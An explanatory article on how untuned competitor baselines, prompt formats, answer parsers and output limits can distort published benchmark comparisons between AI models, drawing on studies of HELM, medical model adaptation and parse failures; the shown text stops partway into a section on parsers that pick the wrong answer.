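# Untuned competitor baselines in published comparisons of AI models

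## What is an untuned baseline, and what makes a comparison fair?

Developers and researchers usually show that an AI model is an improvement by comparing its test scores with those of a baseline, which may be a rival model, an earlier method or the model it started from. A baseline is untuned when the testers chose its settings with less care than the new model's, or used an outdated score for it. For instance, when Google launched Gemini Ultra in December 2023, the model's headline score on a general-knowledge exam came from 32 sampled attempts per question, while the score shown beside it for OpenAI's GPT-4 came from a simpler procedure with five worked examples. Such a comparison can make the new model look better than it is even if every number is accurate.

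### From a question to a score

Most of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. In the simplest case, a benchmark score is the percentage of questions a model gets right. A lot has to happen before anyone can compute that percentage, as an example from *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) shows. The example comes from ARC-Easy, a collection of grade-school science questions. It asks which material makes up most of Earth's core and offers (A) basalt, (B) iron, (C) magma and (D) quartz. The right answer is B.

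The evaluator first turns the question into a prompt, the full text given to the model. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, while a few-shot prompt first shows some solved questions. The evaluator may also ask for a chain of thought, which is written step-by-step reasoning before the answer, and usually specifies the answer's format. The wording varies between templates. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, collected those that popular testing programs use for one science benchmark. In one, OpenAI instructs the model to finish with a line that reads "Answer:" and a letter; in another, it just asks for the letter. The evaluator also picks the sampling settings, chiefly the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next word is, and an output limit, which caps the length of the reply.

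Suppose the model then writes a few lines about planetary formation and ends with "Answer: B". A parser, the code that finds the final answer in a model's text, picks out the B, matches it against the key and records a 1. If the model instead ends with "so the core is mostly iron", a teacher would mark that correct, but a parser that looks for a letter after the word "Answer" finds nothing and records a 0, as it would for a wrong answer. The parse failure rate is the share of responses in which the parser finds no valid answer, and it can differ greatly between models on the same questions. On ARC-Easy, *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a rate of 98.7% for the smallest EuroLLM model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, and 0.0% for the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM model.

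The evaluation harness is the program that sends questions to the model and scores its replies. If the model works as an agent, for example on a programming task, it also uses a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, instructions and limits. "Configuration" here means the combination of prompt, examples, sampling settings, output limit, parser and scaffold.

Some tests do not require the model to write an answer. In the "cloze" format, which suits models that have learned only to continue text, the evaluator leaves out the lettered options, inserts each candidate answer after the question in turn, and checks which one the model rates as most probable. The choice of format can change the score substantially. Gu and colleagues found published scores for one model, Llama2-13B, ranging from 48.8% to 67.6% on ARC-Challenge, the harder companion to ARC-Easy. The highest came from lettered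 options with 25 solved examples, and the lowest from a zero-shot setup that its developers had not fully documented. A claim such as "Llama2-13B scores 49% on ARC-Challenge" is therefore hard to interpret without the configuration.

### What a reported gap contains

Some notation makes the problem exact. Write s(m, c) for the score of model m under configuration c, and s*(m) for the best score that m can reach under any configuration the rules of the test permit. The difference s*(m) − s(m, c) is the model's shortfall under c, and it is never negative. If a paper tests its new model A under configuration cA and the baseline B under cB, then adding and subtracting the two best scores gives

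s(A, cA) − s(B, cB) = [s*(A) − s*(B)] + [s*(B) − s(B, cB)] − [s*(A) − s(A, cA)].

The reported gap equals the true gap, plus the baseline's shortfall, minus the new model's shortfall.

Poor tuning distorts a comparison when it lowers one model's score more than the other's. Suppose models A and B can each score 80% with a suitable prompt. A's developers spend weeks finding a prompt that suits A, then run B with the same prompt, which lowers B's score by 6 points. Their table shows 80% against 74%, although the models are equally good. If B were actually 2 points better than A, the table would still show A ahead by 4. If A's configuration had also lowered its score by 6 points, both models would have scored 74%, and the table would have shown the correct gap but understated both scores.

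Nobody observes s* directly. Elicitation, the search for settings that show what a model can do, finds only the best configuration anyone tried, and a better one may exist. Whether the best score or the average matters more depends on how the model will be used. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) wrote many paraphrases of the same instruction and recorded each model's maximum and average scores across them. On a task of finding rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7b reached 74% with its best paraphrase and averaged 17%. A company that will build one fixed prompt into a product can search for a good paraphrase and should compare maximum scores. Someone who types whatever comes to mind will get something closer to the average. The "true gap" in the equation is the difference between the models' best possible scores, so a reader who cares about typical use needs to replace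 the starred terms with averages.

### Three meanings of a fair comparison

People may call a comparison fair when every model runs under the same configuration, when each runs under its own best configuration after an equal amount of tuning, or when each runs as its developer recommends. The winner can depend on the definition.

Giving every model the same configuration is the easiest rule to check. It shows which model does best in that particular setup, which is what a firm needs to know if it already has a working prompt and wants to swap in another model. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of many models, used the same few-shot prompts for all of them, and acknowledged that some models may be better suited to other prompts. Scores in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) show how much this matters. Biderman,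 Schoelkopf and colleagues ran several models on ARC-Challenge in the cloze format and again with lettered options. The scores for two of the models, in percent, are below; the last row and the gaps are calculated from their figures.

| Prompt | Mistral-7B | GPT-NeoX-20B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze for both | 50.1 | 38.0 | 12.1 |
| Lettered options for both | 72.4 | 26.6 | 45.8 |
| Better of the two for each | 72.4 | 38.0 | 34.4 |

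Both of the upper rows treat the models identically, yet Mistral's lead appears to be nearly 46 points with lettered options and 12 with the cloze format. Lettered options reduce GPT-NeoX to about the level of guessing, a shortfall of 11.4 points, which widens the gap by that amount. The cloze format lowers Mistral's score by 22.3 points and narrows the gap by the same amount. An identical prompt therefore doesn't guarantee equal shortfalls. The worst case is the worked example above, where one side wrote the prompt for its own model and then used it on the rival. Developers can also target a fixed format, and Biderman and colleagues describe some who trained their models to match the exact separators that a public leaderboard used.

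*Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley, 2023) defines a fair study as one that gives every model the same resources for tuning and computation. Such a study tests which method performs better for the same amount of work, or tuning budget. Evaluators can measure this budget in configurations tried or in computing time.

Unequal tuning budgets mislead because the expected best score rises with the number of configurations tried. If an evaluator tries n configurations at random and keeps the best, the chance that none of them scores above v is P(V ≤ v)ⁿ, where V is the score of a single random try. Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, use this to estimate the expected best score for any budget n. Suppose a model scores 80% under one configuration in ten and 70% under the rest. After one try its expected score is 71%. After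 50 tries the expected best is 70 + 10 × (1 − 0.9⁵⁰), or almost exactly 80%. Two copies of this model, one tuned with 50 tries and the other with one, would on average appear to differ by about 9 points.

Even when every model gets the same tuning budget, the winner can depend on the size of that budget. Card and colleagues gave 50 random trials each to logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, and a convolutional neural network, on the task of judging the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with budgets of fewer than ten trials, but the network overtook it with larger ones. Both comparisons are fair under the equal-budget rule. A more recent study of learning algorithms for control tasks, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), found that the rankings on some leaderboards remain sensitive to the tuning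 budget even after scores have begun to level off, so a team can find a strong configuration well before it can trust the ranking. Researchers who claim superiority from an equal-budget comparison should therefore state the budget they used.

The evidence that equal treatment protects rankings is fairly good. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 small image and text models, covering eight designs on each of five benchmarks, and tuned each design with 30 random configurations per run. Good practice is to choose the configuration on separate validation data and use the test data only for the final score. When one model's configuration was chosen by test score and its opponents' configurations were chosen on validation data, 18 of the 40 models changed rank. When every configuration was chosen by test score, 2 did, in swaps between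 models too close to tell apart. The scores were slightly inflated in every case, but the inflation largely cancelled, as the equation predicts. These were small models tuned by a simple random search, and the inflation might cancel less fully with a longer or more sophisticated search.

The remaining rule, to run each model as its developer recommends, shows what each system can do when set up by the people who know it best. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain a widely used evaluation harness, give priority to the procedures of those who train the models, partly because developers have the earliest access to new models and tend to learn first how to get good results from them. Epoch AI makes a similar distinction for agents. It considers a standard scaffold usually enough for comparing models with each other, but says that measuring the best performance possible requires leading products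 such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. However, developers have an incentive to recommend configurations that flatter their models. If one company recommends a single attempt per question and another recommends 32, the scores differ partly because the second company used more computation. The rule also doesn't help with an older open model that its developer no longer works on.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, does not set one rule for every purpose. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends always marking every model's answers by the same criteria. Under this guidance, whether evaluators should also hold the prompt and settings constant depends on what they want to learn, since a prompt that works badly for a model reveals little about what the model could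 do. This seems right, but the same criteria need not mean the same parsing code. A parser that accepts "Answer: B" and rejects "the answer is (B)" marks down models that use the second format, even when it is applied to every model.

Giving both methods an equal tuning budget is the rule that best matches the usual claim in a research paper, that method A is better than method B. It also takes the most resources to follow, which may explain some unfair comparisons.

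### How a baseline ends up weak

People usually picture a weak baseline as one with a mismatched prompt, like the borrowed prompt in the example. An unsuitable answer format or parser can also weaken a baseline, by causing a model's correct answer to be marked wrong. Readers who check only the prompts can miss this problem.

Other weaknesses arise before testing begins. Researchers who train models themselves must choose hyperparameters, which are settings of the training process. One example is the learning rate, which governs how far each training step changes the model. Gundersen and colleagues describe selective tuning, in which researchers carefully tune their favoured algorithm and leave the baselines near their defaults. Fregonara and colleagues cite 2021 work on image classification by Brigato and colleagues, in which a plain baseline beat several specialised methods after researchers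 tuned its learning rate and two other settings.

Researchers sometimes copy a baseline's score from an earlier publication instead of running the baseline themselves. The copied score may reflect another prompt, another parser or an older version of the model. Gundersen and colleagues note cases in which researchers used old results to claim a larger improvement than current results would have allowed. Sometimes, though, researchers have to copy scores. When Meta's researchers introduced the first Llama models, they had to take the scores for PaLM and Chinchilla from the developers' own reports because the public had no access to either model.

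Omitting a simple method is a different fault, which the equation above does not account for. Suppose A beats B when both have excellent configurations. If an old, simple method C would have beaten both, the reported gap is correct but does not show progress. Gundersen and colleagues point to deep learning papers that compared new systems only with other deep learning systems, although simpler baselines did at least as well. They add that weak baselines can spread when researchers reuse another paper's experimental design without questioning it.

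### Leaked test data and chance

Two other problems can produce a false advance, and they call for different remedies. One is leaked test data, where a benchmark's questions or answers were in a model's training data, so the model scores higher than it would on unseen questions. Leakage raises the model's score under good and bad configurations alike, so it inflates s*(A) itself, in the notation above. Testing on new or private questions removes this error, but tuning the baseline more carefully does not.

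Chance is always present, because a benchmark contains a limited number of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats those questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. If each answer is simply right or wrong, a model that scores p on n questions has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 difficult science questions with four options each, so guessing would score 25%, as *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes. A score of 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/198), or about 2.8 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from roughly 74% to 86%.

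Miller combines the standard errors of two separately tested models as √(SE_A² + SE_B²) to get the standard error of their difference. On GPQA Diamond, the false 6-point advance, 80% against 74%, would have a standard error of 4.2 points, so a careful reader would attribute it to chance. When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with various prompts and temperatures, it got averages between 74% and 80% and could not distinguish the differences from noise. It also judged that the prompt now usually matters little for reasoning models on such simple benchmarks.

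When both models answer the same questions, Miller recommends comparing them question by question, which removes the noise that comes from some questions being hard for every model. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the 6-point difference drops from 4.2 to 3.0, and the false advance becomes just large enough to pass the conventional test of significance. MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, has 14,042 test questions, so the standard error there would be about half a point even without this method, and the same 6-point gap between two equally good models would be twelve standard errors. Adding questions reduces the part of a gap that comes from chance but not the part that comes from the baseline's shortfall, so the way to find this error is to rerun the baseline under a better configuration.

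## How much can the choice of prompt change which model wins?

Giving every model the same prompt keeps a comparison accurate only if the prompt lowers every model's score by about the same amount, which isn't the case for many of the models researchers have tested. The size of the error depends on what changes in the prompt and on the kind of model.

### Formats with the same meaning

In 2023 researchers rarely reported the layout of their prompts because they assumed it hardly affected the score. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. For each task they drew ten formats at random from those a person might plausibly have typed. The formats differed in capitalization, spacing, the punctuation between a heading and the text after it, and the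 style of the option labels, such as "(A)" or "[A]". The instruction, the worked examples and their order stayed the same.

Sclar and colleagues found a median gap of 7.5 percentage points between a task's best and worst prompt formats across the models and settings they tried. The largest gap they report is 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. Large gaps remained in bigger models, in models that saw more worked examples, and in a model with extra training in following instructions. They scored each model by which of the permitted answers it gave the highest probability, so a faulty parser can't explain the gaps. When they scored the models' written answers instead, the gaps grew.

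They also measured how often a change of format reversed a comparison between LLaMA-2-13B and the much larger LLaMA-2-70B. When one model led by at least 2 points under one format, the other led by at least 2 points on the same task under another format in 14% of cases. Both leads were statistically significant in 76% of these reversals, so two careful researchers who used different formats could have published opposite conclusions.

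Sclar and colleagues found that whether a format helped one model poorly predicted whether it would help another. If formats help and hurt models more or less at random, some of the error should cancel when a paper averages over many tasks with different formats, but not when a developer has picked the format because it suits the new model.

The choice between lettered options and the cloze format affects models much more consistently. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families on eight benchmarks in both formats, without worked examples. On MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, the models averaged 63.6% with lettered options and 40.1% with the cloze format. On HellaSwag, where the model must pick the most plausible continuation of a scene, they averaged 34.4% with lettered options and 70.8% with the cloze format.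 On any given benchmark, nearly all the models scored higher with the same format. Adding ten worked examples narrowed the difference between formats but often did not close it.

Lee and colleagues think the task explains the pattern. A question that begins "Which of the following" makes little sense until the model has seen the options, while continuing a scene resembles the text prediction that models learn in training. Since the models' scores move in the same direction, a poor prompt lowers every model's score and probably changes the ranking less than the size of the effect suggests. The risk to the ranking is greater when a paper compares a new model with an old one, as the scores of Mistral-7B and GPT-NeoX-20B on ARC-Challenge showed.

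Testers can't reliably choose the format by looking at the questions. Lee and colleagues wrote grammatical rules for assigning each question to a format and trained a classifier on them. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, this lowered accuracy by an average of 17 points compared with using the better single format throughout. A classifier trained on the models' own results did much better, but its inputs included the position of the correct answer, which may explain some of the gains. The gains are therefore weak evidence of what the models could do in an ordinary test.

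### One leaderboard, five prompting methods

A tester might change a prompt's layout by accident and not notice, but researchers also deliberately choose prompting methods, such as asking for a chain of thought or searching for good examples. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these choices affect results on HELM, the public leaderboard that grew out of *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. The Stanford University group tested six models on seven benchmarks using DSPy, a software framework that can build and tune prompts automatically.

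They compared five methods. The starting point was a common HELM configuration, which uses no worked examples and no chain of thought. The second method put HELM's instruction into DSPy's template, and the third also asked for a chain of thought. The last two searched for better prompts, using data separate from the test questions. BFRS tried random sets of worked examples over 16 trials, and MIPROv2, which also rewrote the instruction, ran for 13 trials.

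With the best prompting method for each model, average accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points. The gain ranged from 2.3 points for OpenAI's o3 Mini to 12.6 for Qwen3 4B, the smallest model in the study. Rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks. The table shows some of the scores, in percent, under HELM's prompt and under each model's best prompt.

| Benchmark | Models | HELM's prompt | Best prompt for each |
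|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard general knowledge) | o3 Mini / Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.1 / 76.3 | 78.4 / 80.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Gemini 2.0 Flash / GPT-4o | 84.0 / 81.1 | 84.2 / 90.7 |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | o3 Mini / Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 / 21.0 | 34.7 / 35.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | o3 Mini / Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.6 / 57.0 | 68.4 / 64.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama 3.3 70B / Qwen3 4B | 64.7 / 44.9 | 68.5 / 68.6 |

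Some of these reversals are better supported than others. On MMLU-Pro, the 95% confidence intervals of o3 Mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet overlap under both prompts, so either model might be better. On GSM8K, the intervals overlap under HELM's prompt, but GPT-4o's 6.5-point lead after the prompt change is clear. The most informative change is on MedCalc-Bench, where a 13-point lead, far too large to be chance, became a tie, so the final order there is not meaningful. Llama 3.3 70B similarly lost a 20-point lead over a model about one-eighteenth its size.

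The overall ranking was more stable than the rankings on individual benchmarks. Averaged over all seven benchmarks, the six models finished in the same order under HELM's prompt as under their best prompts, with o3 Mini first and Qwen3 4B last. The prompt would not have changed which general-purpose model someone chose from the averages, but it could have led someone choosing a model for medical calculations to reject Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

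Most of the improvement came from the chain of thought. Averaged over models and benchmarks, accuracy was 60.5% with HELM's prompt, 61.4% with the same instruction in DSPy's template, 66.2% with a chain of thought added, and 66.3% with the two search methods. This also means that Aali and colleagues inflated the 6-point figure only slightly, if at all, by picking each model's best method from its test scores.

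The chain of thought also explains why o3 Mini fell relative to the other models. OpenAI trained it to reason before answering, even when the prompt doesn't ask it to. The other models mostly answered at once unless told to reason. Every model got the same HELM prompt, but it lowered the other five models' scores more than o3 Mini's. A developer who introduced a reasoning model with the MedCalc-Bench scores in the table could have claimed a 13-point lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would have disappeared if the prompt had included a short request to think step by step.

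Aali and colleagues tested this explanation by turning chain of thought on and off while keeping the instructions and examples fixed. Adding it raised GPT-4o's average score on MedCalc-Bench from 19.9% to 26.8% and Qwen3 4B's from 8.7% to 21.7%. Qwen3 4B's standard deviation across prompts also fell from 3.5 points to 1.0, so the other prompt choices mattered less when the model used chain of thought.

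A research group that can afford to train a model can also afford to improve the prompts for its baselines. The chain-of-thought prompt was 164 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than HELM's, and the search methods added more than 1,700. Even the most expensive search cost less than $10.

The study does not establish how much a ranking depends on the search method. When Aali and colleagues tried another prompt optimiser, GEPA, on MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o beat Gemini 2.0 Flash by 73.2% to 69.5%. Gemini had led by about 4 points under both HELM's prompt and the best of the original five methods. The researchers ran each search once, and their confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for random variation in the search. A different random start might therefore have changed some of the closer results.

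### Medical models against the models they came from

The study of HELM doesn't favour any of the models it compares, whereas a research paper usually favours one. The closest controlled test of a comparison with a favoured model comes from medicine. Several groups have trained general-purpose open models further on medical text, such as research articles, and reported that the models became better at medical questions. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven such language models, and two vision-language models that also take images, with the exact models they came from. The two models in each pair have the same size and architecture, so if the testers treat them equally, any difference in score should come from the medical training.

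Jeong and colleagues searched for a good prompt separately for each model and dataset. They combined eleven formats, ten random and one they had written themselves, with ten sets of three worked examples, for up to 110 combinations. In the zero-shot tests, they searched only over the formats. If a medical model's developers had published a complete format for this kind of question, Jeong and colleagues used it and searched only over the examples. They chose the prompts on validation data before running the test questions.

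Wins, losses and ties were based on a 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy, calculated by resampling the test questions 10,000 times. A medical model won if the whole interval lay above zero, lost if it lay below, and otherwise tied. The comparison used 13 text datasets and 8 with images.

With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical language models won 12.1% of these comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. With no examples (zero-shot), they won 9.4%. Jeong and colleagues then repeated the zero-shot comparison with a prompt tuned only for the medical model. They gave the base model the same prompt and counted the higher score as a win, however small the difference. The medical models' win rate rose to 70.5%.

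Part of that rise comes from counting any difference as a win. Under that rule there are almost no ties, and two equally good models would each win about half the time, so 70.5% should be compared with 50% rather than 9.4%. Isolating the prompt's effect requires keeping the significance tests and changing only the tuning. The next table makes that comparison, using averages of the rates that Jeong and colleagues list for each model. The zero-shot row for language models covers six of the seven models because their list for one-sided tuning omits Clinical-Camel-70B.

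| Medical models' results, with significance tests | Separate prompts: wins / losses | Medical model's prompt for both: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, zero-shot (six) | 6.4% / 38.5% | 37.2% / 14.1% |
| Language models, three examples (seven) | 12.1% / 38.2% | 24.3% / 12.1% |
| Vision-language models, zero-shot (two) | 6.3% / 18.8% | 25.0% / 12.5% |
| Vision-language models, three examples (two) | 6.3% / 12.5% | 37.5% / 6.3% |

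One-sided tuning reversed the overall result in every row. In the zero-shot setting, the six language models went from losing six times as often as they won to winning more than twice as often as they lost. The models in each pair stayed the same, so in the notation of the previous section, the whole difference is the base model's shortfall under a prompt chosen for the other model.

Dropping the tests accounts for the rest of the rise, to 70.5% for the language models and 62.5% for the vision-language models. For the vision-language models, this step mattered more than the prompt. Five of their eight datasets had only 25 test questions each, so a raw lead on one of them is weak evidence that one model is better.

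*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the study, shows how slight the differences between prompts can be. On MMLU's clinical-knowledge questions, Clinical-Camel-70B did best when the prompt had the word "Question" between asterisks, followed by an equals sign. Its base model, LLaMA-2-70B, did best with three hash marks before the word and a colon after it. The instruction was identical, though the worked examples could differ. Across the medical-knowledge datasets, when each model had its own prompt, Clinical-Camel won none of the comparisons that used three worked examples and lost 36.4%. When both models used Clinical-Camel's prompts, it won 54.5% and lost none.

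Unusually, one-sided tuning made BioMistral-7B look worse. It won 46.2% of its three-example comparisons when Jeong and colleagues tuned the prompts for both models, and none when the base model used BioMistral's prompt. BioMistral's own score should have been the same both times, so the base model must have done better with BioMistral's prompt than with the one the search had found for it. BioMistral's developers had published a complete format, and the search for the base model may never have tried anything like it. This result weakens the study's most prominent exception, because BioMistral was the only medical language model that won more often than it lost both with and without worked examples. It also shows that a search over 110 combinations can still leave a baseline untuned.

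The other exceptions were less consistent. When the prompt included three examples, OpenBioLLM-70B won 30.8% of its comparisons and lost none, but without examples it lost more than it won. Clinical-Camel did the reverse.

Some of the medical models' losses reflect the way they answered. In a separate set of runs, Jeong and colleagues let the models output only an option letter, which rules out rambling or ambiguous answers. The medical language models then lost 14.5% of their zero-shot comparisons, down from about 34% when they could write freely, and won 16.9%. BioMedGPT-LM-7B's loss rate fell from 84.6% to 7.7%. The evidence that medical training made little difference to what these models knew is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm. One-sided tuning still raised their zero-shot win rate under this rule, from 16.9% to 33.3% with significance tests and to 68.0% without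 them.

Jeong and colleagues note that they tested only some of the available medical models, and only on questions with fixed answers. Medical training might help more with open-ended questions or extracting information from clinical notes, or as a starting point for further training on a specific task.

The longer version examined two of these possibilities, using ten medical language models and 22 text datasets, eight of them based on clinical notes. On the notes, the medical models won 28.0% of zero-shot comparisons and lost 36.0%. Tuning the prompt only for the medical model and skipping significance tests raised its win rate to 60.0%, so the same mistake would have misled researchers there too. After Jeong and colleagues further trained both models in each pair on a dataset's own examples, the medical models won 53.8% of the medical-knowledge comparisons and lost none, but the average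 gain was only 1.6 points. On the clinical notes, over 90% of comparisons were ties. The developers of these models were therefore right that medical training can help, but the benefit was small and did not appear in the kind of prompting test that many of them had used as evidence.

Jeong and colleagues also looked at how developers had originally evaluated the nine groups of medical models in the study. Six of the nine papers or releases compared the medical model with its base model. Two made some allowance for sensitivity to prompts, and none tested whether the differences were statistically significant.

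### Which models and tasks still depend on the prompt

Most of these results come from models that are now several generations old, and newer models seem less sensitive to wording. The clearest counter-evidence is Epoch AI's test of gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, which found no clear effect of prompt or temperature. Scores varied about as much between runs with the same settings as between runs with different settings. Epoch AI also found that developers' published scores on this benchmark match those from independent runs, which would be unlikely if small differences in prompts mattered much.

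The test could still have missed a modest effect. With only 198 questions, a difference of 3 or 4 points between two prompts would be hard to detect, which is as large as some of the leads developers advertise.

*Evaluation is All You Need* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured these effects more precisely by running each question 64 times on small reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill series. Moving the instruction from after the question to before it changed scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, by less than 2 points. On GPQA Diamond, changing the order of the options or the position of the correct answer usually changed scores by more than 5 points, while repeating the test with nothing changed moved them by at most 0.7. This is consistent with Epoch AI's result, which came from testing gpt-oss with different instructions and temperatures, without deliberately moving the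 correct answer.

The order of the answer choices can make a model seem to improve on a baseline when a researcher copies the baseline's published score. DeepSeek's official GPQA Diamond score for its 7-billion-parameter distilled model is 49.1%. Zhu and colleagues got 54.7% from the same model with the correct answer always listed first, as some open-source testing programs do by default. A team that trained the model further without improving it, then tested it with such a program, could report a gain of more than 5 points over the official score. Other settings may also have contributed to the difference. In either case, the remedy is to rerun the baseline under identical conditions, as Zhu and colleagues advise, instead of citing its official score.

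The template can matter for reasoning models too. In the study of HELM, o3 Mini scored 57.6% on GPQA with HELM's prompt and 66.6% when Aali and colleagues put the same instruction into DSPy's template, before asking for a chain of thought or adding examples. The template may have changed how the model presented its answers, which would make this more a parsing problem than a reasoning one, since a template seems unlikely to have improved the model's grasp of science by 9 points.

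Results on individual questions can also change widely while the average stays steady. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School asked GPT-4o each question 100 times under each condition. Replacing "Please" with "I order" changed the success rate on some questions by up to 60 percentage points, but the changes went in both directions and offset one another in the average. A benchmark comparison may still hold, but a company that needs reliable answers to a few particular questions could easily pick the wrong model from a handful of trials.

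Prompts still matter a good deal when the task needs explaining. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a clinical note contained a medical error. With the benchmark's standard prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5 was right 66.9% of the time and Qwen3-32B, an open model that a hospital could run itself, was right 57.8% of the time. Automatic prompt tuning with GEPA raised these scores to 78.5% and 69.0%, so even GPT-5, a reasoning model, gained almost 12 points.

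Using these figures, a paper promoting the open model could compare that model's tuned score of 69.0% with an untuned baseline, GPT-5's 66.9%, and claim that it had beaten a leading commercial system. With 925 test notes, that 2-point lead is about one standard error, so chance could explain it. When both models are tuned, GPT-5 leads by 9.5 points, which chance could not plausibly explain. Myles and colleagues report all four scores, and they cite the first medical study by Jeong and colleagues as a reason to tune general-purpose models as carefully as specialised ones.

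The gain in this case may have come partly from telling the models what the benchmark counts as an error. During the search, GEPA had access to training notes together with the erroneous sentences and their corrections, and it could add information from these examples to the prompt. Aali and colleagues saw only small gains for the stronger models on the same benchmark, Medec, and suspected that the models lacked the necessary knowledge. The later result suggests that a longer search, or a more capable model, can find improvements that a short search misses. The very smallest models gained nothing from tuning, and Qwen3-1.7B's score fell from 53.9% to 51.5%.

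For a current reasoning model on a multiple-choice exam, a standard prompt with shuffled answers is probably enough for a fair comparison, provided the parser works. Researchers have more reason to tune the baseline's prompt if the baseline is an older open model or reasons only when told to, or if the task depends on criteria the question doesn't state. On agent tasks, the prompt is only one part of the scaffold, and Epoch AI considers the choice of scaffold the largest single influence on the score.

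## How do parsers, output limits and hosting turn right answers into wrong ones?

A model that can answer a benchmark question correctly may still get no credit for it. The parser may fail to find the answer, or the output limit may cut the reply off before the answer appears. If an outside company hosts the model, the request may fail before the model writes anything. Testers often record these failures as wrong answers, and the failures seldom occur at the same rate for every model in a comparison.

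### The arithmetic of unread answers

Suppose a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly and has a parse failure rate of *f*. If the failures have nothing to do with whether the answer was right, the measured accuracy is

a(1 − f).

If two models both answer 80% of questions correctly, but the parser fails on 1% of the first model's responses and 15% of the second's, they score 79.2% and 68%. The first model appears to lead by 11 points, although the two are equally accurate.

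In practice, failures often depend on the question, because hard questions tend to produce long replies, which are more likely to hit the output limit or bury the answer. If *r* is the share of unparsed responses that were actually right, the measured accuracy becomes *a* − *fr*. Suppose the second model's failures fall mostly on hard questions, of which it gets 40% right. Its score is then 80 − 0.15 × 40, or 74%. If every unparsed response was right, its score is 65%. When a paper reports the parse failure rate *f*, readers can therefore place the true accuracy between the measured score and that score plus *f*, provided the parser reads the other answers correctly.

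Excluding unparsed responses does not reliably fix this. If the failures fall on hard questions, as in the 74% case, the model gets 74 right out of the remaining 85, or 87%, which is too high. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) excluded such responses, but a manual check of 500 responses found failures in only 1.3%, too few to matter much. In nearly half of those, the model gave several contradictory answers, which no parser could have resolved.

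Failure rates can be far higher. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, asked five models to sort 200 news articles into four categories, with between zero and eight worked examples in the prompt. They scored the models by F1, which combines two measures. For the Sports category, precision is the share of articles labelled Sports that really are about sports, and recall is the share of real sports articles that the model labelled Sports. With precision P and recall R,

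F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

A model with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 gets only 0.45, so a high F1 requires both to be high. Dwivedi and Soni averaged F1 over the four categories. They then replaced their parser, with these results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Worked examples | Parse failures: first / corrected parser | F1: first parser | F1: corrected parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% / 0% | 0.796 | 0.907 |
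| 2 | 62% / 0% | 0.366 | 0.635 |
| 5 | 76% / 2% | 0.256 | 0.785 |
| 8 | 51.5% / 2% | 0.513 | 0.781 |

With five examples, the first parser lowered F1 by 0.53, more than four times the real loss of 0.12 from adding the examples. Dwivedi and Soni call the parser's effect roughly twice the real loss, but they use the 0.27 loss that occurred with two examples.

The parser also affected the ranking. When tested without examples, Llama would have ranked fourth of the five models under the first parser, but its corrected score was the highest. Its lead over Google's Gemini Flash Lite, which scored 0.886, is small enough to be due to chance. Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini had no parse failures, so the faulty parser did not lower their scores.

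Dwivedi and Soni blame the failures on wordy replies, but the code they print for the first parser searches for a category name anywhere in the reply, so it would have found "World" in the reply they give as an example of a failure. They also capped replies at 20 tokens, which would probably have cut that example off before the category name. The scores are therefore better evidence that the scoring code mattered than of what was wrong with it.

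### Parsers that pick the wrong answer

Testers can see a problem when many responses fail to parse, but they get no such warning when the parser extracts an answer the model didn't mean. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) report being misled this way in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They had trained open models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek, and they compared each with the model it came from. The prompt asked for a final line stating the chosen letter, but their scoring code gave that line no priority and took the last option mentioned anywhere in the response.

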